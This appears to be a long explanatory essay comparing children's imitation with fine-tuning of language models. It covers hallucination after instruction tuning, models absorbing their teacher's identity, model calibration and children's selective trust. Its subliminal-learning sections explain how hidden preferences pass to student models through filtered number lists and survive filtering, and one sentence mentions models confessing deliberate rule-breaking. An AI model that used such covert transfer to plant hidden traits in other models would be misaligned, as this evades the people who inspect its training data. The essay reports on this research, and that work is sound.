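In the peer-reviewed conference paper *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) studied what fine-tuned models copy. They trained Llama 2 and other open models on collections of 1,000 to 326,000 examples, some written by people and some by ChatGPT.

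They compared two ways of training. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction, called an adapter. For each table of parameters $W$, the correction is a product of two thin tables:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Ghosh and colleagues used a rank of 8.

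One study took each response from a fine-tuned model and checked, token by token, how likely the base model was to continue it in the same way. After LoRA fine-tuning, the two models differed mainly in the opening words of sentences, such as "However". For the smallest Llama 2 model, the average divergence between their predictions was nearly 0.5 in the first 5% of each sentence and below 0.2 in the rest. After full fine-tuning, it was about 1.1 in the first 5% and 0.6 to 0.7 in the rest. GPT-4 also rated a model trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual and helpful than one fully fine-tuned on 326,000.

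The fully fine-tuned models copied the habit of writing at length. Ghosh and colleagues used LIMA, a set of about 1,000 long and mostly expert answers, and had GPT-4 cut them down to the essentials. They fine-tuned one model on the long answers and another on the short ones, and four experts compared the results. In 32.5% of cases, only the model trained on long answers invented facts to fill out its response, and in another 18%, only that model got the central facts wrong. For example, its list of Einstein's later work began with real papers but then included invented ones on the quantum theory of the zinc and silver atoms. In 11.5% of cases, both answers were accurate and the experts preferred the longer one for its detail.

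These figures probably make the short answers look better than they were. The experts sorted each pair into one of five categories, none of which covers cases where only the model trained on short answers made something up. One of the paper's examples is such a case. When asked why Apollo 13 failed, the model trained on long answers correctly blamed an oxygen tank, while the other claimed the spacecraft had crashed into the water and left its crew paralysed.

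Ghosh and colleagues also had the experts mark phrases that were false or unhelpful and search the training data for examples that could have supplied them. They linked 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully fine-tuned models to an example on a similar subject, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from models trained with LoRA. One model's output gave "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest word in English. The phrase appeared in its training data as a nickname for Spokane, home of the world's *largest* basketball tournament.

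This looks more like interference than a learned habit of guessing, because the model gives an answer that belongs to a similar question. But the links depend on the experts' judgement. Ghosh and colleagues did not remove the suspected examples and retrain the models to see whether the errors disappeared.

The comparison between the two training methods is also hard to interpret because Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that lower-rank adapters need higher learning rates. The adapters may therefore have borrowed fewer phrases only because they learned less from the examples.

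### Has the false promise held up?

The main claim in the 2023 paper is that a model can learn a better-informed writer's style without learning what the writer knows. Ghosh and colleagues' results support this claim, as does Lin and colleagues' pilot study with biographies written from documents.

Fine-tuning can add knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues' model learned unfamiliar facts, though it became less accurate on facts it already knew. Ghosh and colleagues limit their conclusions to general-purpose data and allow that narrower training, such as on worked mathematics solutions, may teach real skills. Gudibande and colleagues had already seen something similar with the short factual questions.

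Developers have kept training models on other models' output despite the pessimism of Gudibande and colleagues about imitation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) notes that developers now commonly train small models on the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain much more information than a finished answer, and Gudibande and colleagues could not get them from ChatGPT. Their 2023 result is therefore best read as a warning about cheap, general imitation by a much weaker model.

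### Confidence

Tone changed faster than the other features that Gudibande and colleagues measured. After 20 million tokens, 99% of the student models' answers sounded authoritative, but their use of lists was still well short of ChatGPT's. When nearly every answer sounds authoritative, users can infer almost nothing from tone about which ones are right. ChatGPT sounded authoritative just as often, but it had more knowledge to justify that tone.

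A model can sound sure and still be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. When such a model claims to be 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time. Gudibande and colleagues measured only how the answers sounded. Some of the rise from 57% may also come from the base model often going off topic, since a rambling reply rarely sounds authoritative.

Kim and colleagues' more recent work on self-distillation comes closer to testing whether students learn certainty from their teachers. Their students expressed uncertainty less often after learning from better-informed teachers, as Gao's argument would lead us to expect. Models can also learn to express doubt from demonstrations, as Kang and colleagues showed with well-placed refusals.

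None of these experiments varied tone alone. ChatGPT's answers differed from the base model's in content as well as confidence, and GPT-4 removed claims as well as words when it shortened the LIMA answers. A cleaner test would use two teachers that state the same facts, one with hedges and one without, and compare how well each student's confidence tracks its accuracy. Without that test, it is hard to say how many confident errors come from the copied tone and how many from training on unfamiliar facts.

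### Which model the student claims to be

Students can also pick up their teacher's name. In an experiment posted on an online forum, training on about 1,000 of a teacher's answers was enough to make some students claim to be that teacher. But Claude's answers also read like Claude, so the experiment couldn't show whether the students were responding to the style or to something else about the model.

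In 2026, other researchers separated the two by having one model imitate another. They too posted their results on a forum, without peer review. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered the same 1,000 requests while imitating each of the other two. The prompt named the model to imitate in half of the data sets and showed three of its answers without naming it in the other half. The researchers removed explicit references to identity, then fine-tuned three students on each of the 12 sets, for a total of 36 fine-tuning runs. The students were versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

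They then asked each student 22 questions about what it was, eight times each. On average, students claimed to belong to the writer's family 17.7 percentage points more often than students trained on human answers did. When the writer imitated another model, students claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 points more often than after training on the writer's ordinary answers (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2). A student trained on Gemini's impression of Claude, for instance, would usually still lean towards Gemini.

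The teachers had at least partly succeeded at the imitation. A classifier trained to tell the three teachers' ordinary answers apart was right 82% of the time. Its score for the imitated model was 13.7 points higher on the imitations than on the same writers' ordinary answers, and 10.6 points higher on the students' later answers to neutral prompts. So the students had picked up some of the imitated model's style but not its name.

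The imitations were only partial. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier still scored the student's writing as most like the model that produced the training text. The students may therefore have been following the stronger of two visible styles. One result counts against this explanation. When Gemini imitated GPT from three examples, the students' writing moved about 30 points towards GPT across three repeated runs, but their claims to be GPT fell slightly.

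The 17.7 points are harder to interpret. Training on human answers made the students much less likely to identify as themselves, and training on a model's answers usually had a smaller effect. GPT-OSS belongs to the GPT family, so when it called itself GPT after training on GPT's answers, it may have been keeping its own identity. The results also varied between students. Qwen called itself GPT less often after training on GPT's ordinary answers, while DeepSeek moved 28 points from Gemini towards Claude when a prompt told its teacher, Gemini, to imitate Claude by name.

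Nobody has identified what in the text transfers the identity. A classifier could recognise the text's style even without any names. In the earlier experiment, rewriting the answers in crude "caveman" English removed nearly all the identity transfer in two of three students, so the wording evidently contributed to the transfer in those two. A student may claim to be Claude when answering a question, but the experiment does not show that it behaves like Claude in other ways.

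### A preference hidden in numbers

A teacher model can pass on a trait even through text that appears unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, calling it subliminal learning, and published it in the peer-reviewed journal *Nature* in 2026. Most of the later studies described here are preprints.

In the usual procedure, as Feng and colleagues describe it, researchers give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, such as "You love owls." They then ask it to continue lists of numbers of up to three digits, and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. They fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. The student is then more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

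The effect can be large. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that had a preference for cats. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, note that preferences can also pass through code and written reasoning. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reaches the first student in a chain of models fades only slowly as each model trains the next.

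The student doesn't always acquire the teacher's exact trait. In Nief, Fu and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine, and students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that most experiments use teachers that like the animal, so they cannot show whether the student has come to like it too or just tends to mention it.

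No reader could find the preference in the numbers, but it leaves a statistical trace. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones, drawn according to how often each number had come first in the teacher's lists. In Pythia, a family of small open models, the random lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, but in OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across lists greatly weakened transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

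### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different parameters. They offered a theoretical explanation. As Tang and colleagues summarise it, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student that started from the same parameters towards the teacher, under suitable conditions.

A simplified version fits in two lines. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that a little training on owls then changes the teacher's parameters by $\Delta_T$. The student now takes one small training step that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's on prompts about numbers. To a good approximation, the step is

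$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $J$ is a table of how much each output on those prompts changes when each parameter changes. To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The right-hand side contains a squared length, so it cannot be negative. If the training on owls changed the teacher's number outputs at all, the student moves at least slightly in the same direction, even though its prompts never mention owls. A student with a different starting point would have a different $J$, and the product would no longer be a square, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

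This argument doesn't show that the student's parameters will move far enough to change its favourite animal. It also applies directly only to a teacher whose parameters have changed, while the usual teacher has the same parameters as the student and gets its preference from a system prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with both fine-tuned and prompted teachers, so the theory directly covers only some of their results.

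Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for the rest. They measured the average shift that a prompt such as "You love cats" causes in the teacher's internal activations, and used it as a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When they kept the prompt but removed this direction from the teacher, the student acquired almost none of the preference from the number lists. Adding the direction without the prompt was enough for the student to acquire it. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference.

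On this account, shifting the student's activations the way the prompt shifted the teacher's improves the student's predictions of the teacher's numbers. In another model, the same shift would have a different effect on the numbers. The account also helps predict which preferences will transfer to the student. For four of the 16 animals that Blank and colleagues tested on Qwen, adding the direction did not make the model favour the animal, and students did not learn to favour those animals either.

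### How much depends on the model and the training

Tang and colleagues challenge the idea that teacher and student must share a starting point. They trained many pairs of small Pythia models and compared each student with controls that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers:

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
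| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. Transfer occurred more often than chance would explain in every group, so a shared starting point isn't necessary. But the typical gain was tiny without one, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's ability to model ordinary text.

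Transfer was more robust when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. This transfer is less hidden, however, because the student can learn from the probability the teacher gives to "bear" even where the word never appears. Removing animal names from the loss greatly weakened transfer in a related version of this experiment.

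Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none with full fine-tuning, and concluded that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA. When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose. Full fine-tuning gave only 3% cat answers on the 25,800 lists but transferred the preference with far more data, so LoRA strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning on Pythia, as did *Subliminal Steering* (2026) with teachers whose preferences came from steering vectors.

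Ghosh and colleagues found the reverse for borrowed phrases, which were much rarer with LoRA. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting a model's training favours simple solutions. A small adapter has little room to memorise thousands of lists, so a single broad shift towards cats may be the easiest way to fit them. Restricting how much a model can change may therefore protect it from copying particular phrases but make it more likely to copy a general disposition.

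Nief and colleagues also found that the acquired preference can depend heavily on context. Students trained under a system prompt calling them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 98% of their answers under the same prompt, but in about 1% under Qwen's default prompt.

### Do names and preferences pass in the same way?

A student model can pick up its teacher's name or favourite animal from text that mentions neither, so deleting explicit references is not enough to prevent this. Rewriting the text weakens both kinds of transfer. Rewriting it in crude English removed most of the identity transfer in two students, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that paraphrasing destroys the signal in subliminal learning.

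But names passed between quite different models, for instance from Gemini to DeepSeek, where the argument about shared parameters does not apply. A student that was never trained on text by or about Claude has no basis for linking a writing style to that name. Identity transfer probably depends on links between style and name learned in pretraining, while subliminal learning works with numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

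Phantom transfer, a variant of subliminal learning, seems a closer match. In these experiments, a teacher with a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests. Researchers remove every answer that seems to reveal the preference, but the preference still passes between different models. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work in which human readers and language models could often find subtle traces of it in the filtered text. The answers in the identity experiment also had recognisable features, and the researchers who ran it do not regard it as a clean case of subliminal learning.

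The two findings differ most in what prompting the teacher achieved. A teacher told that it loves owls passed that preference on to its students, but when Gemini was told to answer as Claude, its students usually did not adopt Claude's name. This may be because the owl prompt gives the teacher a preference of its own, while the imitation prompt tells it to play a role. The teachers in the imitation experiment also came from different model families than most of their students, so any hidden effect of the prompt on the teachers' word choice may not have carried over. Repeating that experiment with a teacher and student that share a base model would help separate these explanations.

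## Where children's copying and model fine-tuning agree and differ

A child who copies an adult's taps on a clear box can see the action being copied. A student model fine-tuned on a teacher model's lists of numbers can pick up the teacher's preference for owls, even though no reader could find that preference in the lists. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's 2023 comparison of children and language models covers more ordinary copying, in which models pass on what people have written.

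Yiu and colleagues group language models with writing, libraries and search engines as technologies that let people learn what others already know. A library, for example, can store the results of an experiment but can't run one. Children learn from others too, and Yiu and colleagues cite overimitation as a case where learning from others conflicts with seeking the truth, because the child passes on a step even though nothing about the puzzle box suggests the step is needed.

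In one test, children, adults and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses, a teapot with a round base, and a stove. Children and adults mostly chose the teapot. The models of the time were good at identifying the ruler as the object that goes with a compass, but worse than people at choosing the teapot to draw the circle.

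Those scores are now out of date, but better ones wouldn't settle the argument. A model might choose the teapot because it has worked out that the round base can be traced, or because somebody once wrote about drawing around a pot. Yiu and colleagues' claim is about where a model's answers come from, which is hard to infer from a score. Their claim also fits SFT better than later training that rewards checkable answers.

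Yiu and colleagues accept that goals and causal understanding shape children's imitation. Hoehl and colleagues describe an example, which they call rational imitation. Infants aged 14 months watched an adult operate a device with her head. They tended not to copy her if her hands had been occupied, which gave her a reason to use her head that the infants didn't have.

If a model allowed for the demonstrator's circumstances, as children can, it would leave out the botanist's birthplace because it can't consult the library that the biographer used. SFT trains the model to copy the biographer and state a birthplace anyway.

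The two learners compare as follows:

| | Child with a clear box | Model in SFT |
|---|---|---|
| What it can tell | That the tap moves nothing, though she may not draw that conclusion | Often whether a name is familiar, less reliably whether an answer is wrong |
| Why it copies | A mistaken idea of the box, a wish to be like the adult, a rule, or no particular thought | Each update makes the demonstrator's words more probable |
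| Whether it can leave things out | Yes, and she still gets the sticker | Not from the text it trains on, though it may make little use of what the text states |
| What corrects it | Sometimes, seeing somebody succeed without the tap | Different demonstrations, or later training that penalises wrong answers |
| What the copying is good for | Learning techniques and customs whose purpose she can't see | Learning a format, getting better at recalling half-known facts, slowly storing new ones |

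### What a model registers about its own ignorance

A model's equivalent of a visibly useless step would be internal information that it lacks a fact, whether or not it uses that information.

There is some evidence that models contain information about what they know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components, and found some components that marked whether the model recognised a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Changing these could make the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers found the components in the base model, but changing them also affected refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have used a signal that was already there, which would explain how Kang and colleagues' model learned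 from well-placed examples when to refuse.

But recognising a name is only a rough guide to what a model knows, because it can recognise the botanist without knowing where she was born. It is harder for a model to tell whether a particular answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) separates this ability, which it calls discrimination, from calibration. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

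A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, most values for realistic factual questions fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a model that got 25% of its answers wrong and had to reduce this to 5% by declining to answer. With a discrimination score of 0.71, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. This fell to about 28% at 0.85, and below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

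The exact percentages depend on how the simulated confidence scores were spread, but they suggest why the model trained with Recall Rewrite refused to describe Lovenox and not just the Danish archer. A model that can't tell its errors from its knowledge can avoid errors only by also withholding some of what it knows. Yona and colleagues suspect that this limit is hard to remove, and argue that recent models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts. They cite an experiment in which models learned to confess to deliberate rule-breaking but not to making up facts. We would expect this result if the models can't detect their own factual errors, though a better training method might still teach them to confess to those.

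### Facts that a model stores but doesn't produce

Some of the facts that fine-tuning studies class as unknown may be stored all the same. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for them by scoring many possible answers to each question and measuring how often a right answer beat a wrong one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

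The researchers compared two kinds of scores for answers. External scores use only the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores come from a simple classifier, trained on other questions, that judges an answer from the model's internal activity.

One question was who makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The researchers scored two right answers and four wrong ones, then compared each right answer with each wrong one, for eight pairs in total. The model gave the right answer a higher probability in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked the right answer higher in five pairs, and the classifier did so in all eight.

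The full test covered about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it was missing. The classifier found on average 40% more knowledge than the best external score, ranging from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked above every wrong answer a right answer that the model hadn't produced once in 1,000 attempts.

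The fine-tuning studies sampled far fewer answers from the model, so they would have counted those facts as unknown. Some of their "unknown" examples may therefore have trained the model to produce facts it had already stored.

A classifier trained by researchers can show that a model contains information, but not that the model can use it. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that recognising a wrong answer is easier than knowing the right one, so they compared many answers to the same question instead of judging single statements.

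In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) questioned larger models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For instance, a model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

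GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. The gap is partly due to the definitions, because a fact counted as encoded after success on at least one of two tasks, but as known only after success on all four questions. The definitions don't explain the whole pattern, however. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6% of these encoded facts on the same four questions.

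Some models are trained to write out intermediate reasoning before answering, which is usually called thinking. Thinking let these models recover 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The facts didn't need several steps of deduction, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. They compare a stored fact that the model can't recall directly to a word on the tip of one's tongue.

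Yona and colleagues cite studies in which thinking led to more made-up answers and fewer refusals. The two findings are compatible, since extra thinking could help a model retrieve a fact it has stored and also lead it to produce a false one when it has none. To use thinking well, a model would have to distinguish these cases. The facts in Calderon and colleagues' study all come from Wikipedia, whereas a model may well have stored nothing about a botanist who appears in only one regional archive.

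A model that refused whenever it should might still be using a shortcut, such as declining whenever a name looks unusual. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that heuristics can make a model's reports match its performance even if it has no awareness of its own state, and that research on people has the same problem. Direct tests give mixed results. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT models largely failed to predict what they would later remember, but that rewarding accurate self-assessment during training made models' expressions of uncertainty more reliable.

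### Repeating a claim and repeating an action

When a model learns from the biography that the botanist was born in Tartu, the closest parallel in childhood is being told something by an adult, rather than copying the tap on the lid. A child who hears that the universe is 13.8 billion years old can't check it and has to decide whether to take the speaker's word. She sees no evidence against the claim, unlike the children who saw the gap in the cut-off container. If the speaker knows the subject, believing the claim is a good way to learn and isn't excessive.

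Accepting a claim usually means learning its content. A child who learns where one botanist was born doesn't then name a town for every botanist she is asked about. SFT trains the model on the fact and on the act of stating it at the same time, and models learn unknown facts more slowly than known ones. A model may therefore learn that biographies contain birthplaces well before it learns this birthplace. Such a model's copying is more like copying the tap than accepting testimony, because the model names a birthplace without the knowledge that gave the demonstrator a reason to name one.

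Children may also pick up habits of speech from confident adults. Experiments on testimony rarely test for this because they measure what a child believes, not how she later answers questions herself.

### Whom children believe

Children trust some people more than others. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* (2026) describes the usual experiment, in which one adult names familiar objects correctly and another names them wrongly. The two adults then give different names, "mido" and "toma", to an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter asks the child which it is.

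Koenig and Harris's *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (2005) reports three experiments on which speakers preschoolers trust, with 119 children in total. Four-year-olds expected a speaker who had been accurate to be right again, and both asked for and accepted her names for new objects. Three-year-olds did not distinguish between an accurate and an inaccurate speaker, but they trusted a speaker who knew the names of objects over one who didn't. In the last experiment, children were also selective about nonverbal information.

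Koenig and Harris suggested that three-year-olds understand that people can lack knowledge but not that they can hold false beliefs. Pasquini et al. (2007) return to this explanation, but their experiment makes it less convincing. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) describes how the speakers in that experiment stayed in the same places, the experimenter repeated what each had said, and the children heard four names from each speaker instead of three. Three-year-olds could then keep track of who had been accurate, so at least part of their earlier difficulty may have been with memory.

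The general finding that children learn selectively is well supported. *How Children Learn from Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) reviewed 63 papers with 6,525 participants and found selective word learning even in the youngest groups. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* combined 51 studies of children aged three to six and found medium-to-large preferences for knowledgeable speakers. But children also preferred speakers with attractive social traits, which are a poor guide to what a speaker knows.

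Researchers disagree about how much reasoning lies behind these choices. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note that young children expect nice people to be clever, which suggests that they follow a simple rule of thumb. Yet from the age of three, children who have met one person good at naming toys and another good at mending them ask the first for a name and the second for a repair.

Children also use tone to decide whom to believe. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that four- and five-year-olds preferred to believe a confident speaker over a hesitant one. When the hesitant speaker had been more accurate, though, the older children were more likely to choose her.

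Children also prefer informative speakers. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026), they relied more on informative statements whose accuracy they couldn't judge than on uninformative statements that had to be true. By age five, they also preferred to learn new words from the informative speakers. This is a sensible way to find good teachers, but it could also favour somebody who makes things up. The tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise can similarly reward models for guessing.

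### What fine-tuning could use as a cue

In ordinary SFT, the training text doesn't normally include the demonstrator's name or past accuracy, and every response contributes to the loss in the same way. Tone doesn't help much in judging reliability either, because nearly all the responses sound confident.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would use a cue added to its training text. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained Pythia 2.8B on definitions of the aliases, such as a statement that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and on questions and answers that used the aliases, such as what xyz did. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

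The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions about them. The model later answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it appeared across 20 repetitions with different strings and was greater in larger models.

Throughout this training, the model learned to reproduce both kinds of definition about equally well. It could not leave out a definition with a bad tag, but it used that definition less when answering questions. So a model can copy a sentence without fully treating it as true, somewhat as a child can repeat a claim she doubts.

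When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one. This doesn't fit a simple explanation based on trust, and the researchers could not explain it. The model also had many examples in which it could check the tags against the answers, which a typical set of human-written responses doesn't provide.

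Even a perfect label for reliable writers wouldn't solve the problem with the biography, because its writer was reliable. Miosga et al. (2020) argue that good learners should consider their own knowledge as well as the speaker's. The less a learner knows, the more she should rely on a knowledgeable speaker. By that rule, a model should rely on the writer most for the facts it lacks.

Recall Rewrite does the opposite and removes those facts from the training responses. Both approaches make sense because they serve different aims. The unknown fact is valuable for teaching the model where this botanist was born, but it is a bad example of how to answer questions in general, since the model will have to answer most of them without the writer's help. An ideal learner would accept the birthplace without copying the writer's confidence. Developers could try tagging responses by whether the writer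 had looked things up, then asking the model to answer as someone who hadn't. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result suggests that a model might use such a tag, but they tested what the model believed, not how readily it guessed.

### Copying what one doesn't understand

Whiten and colleagues' rule of copying everything first and refining it later works best when a learner can't see what each step does.

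In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root that can release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon grate and wash it, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but enough poison can remain to cause serious harm years later. A cook who dropped every step with no visible effect would save a lot of work, and might never connect her family's illness with skipping them.

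The cassava example is good evidence that copying can preserve knowledge nobody could easily rediscover. It is weaker evidence about overimitation, because the cassava steps have an effect, unlike the tap on the clear box. Cassava processing is more like the opaque box, where chimpanzees copy too. Defending the tap on the clear box requires the further claim that copying everything takes less effort than judging each step.

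Critics of this view of culture, including the psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, argue that people's own reasoning about tools and materials plays a larger part in how techniques develop. Copying can preserve a method of preparing cassava, but someone had to notice that some methods were safer. Examples like this also make copying look more reliable than it is, because we hear mostly about traditions that worked.

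Hoehl and colleagues open their review with the example of some Melanesian movements whose members, after contact with European colonists, built wooden planes and radio stations and drilled with wooden bayonets, hoping that their ancestors would send them goods. They chose to copy European actions that had no obvious purpose and seemed to go with the arrival of goods. This is a reasonable policy for someone who can't see how a thing works, but it failed because they copied only the outward form of the planes and radios.

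Washing cassava the way others do works even if the cook doesn't know why, because the washing acts on the poison. But when a model copies the form of a sentence giving a botanist's birthplace, it doesn't copy the writer's research, so the birthplace it gives for the next botanist may be made up.

Training on facts a model seems to lack can still have benefits. The model may eventually store them, though Kaplan and colleagues found, using invented names, that this can greatly impair its recall of older facts when the new names resemble the old ones. The model may also have stored some of the facts already, in which case an example could help it retrieve them. Neither benefit helps with a question whose answer the model has never stored.

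Yona and colleagues make the best case for answering those questions at all. If a model withholds everything it is unsure of, users lose many answers that would have been right. They propose that the model should give its uncertain answers but say how unsure it is, as a doctor can offer a hypothesis without presenting it as a diagnosis. They define "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a different one.

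Copying a writer's confident sentences won't teach a model to match its stated confidence to the consistency of its answers. A model that learned to do this could still make confident errors, because it can be consistently wrong. Becker and colleagues' model gave the same wrong figure for dark matter every time, so by this standard it could honestly have said that it was confident.
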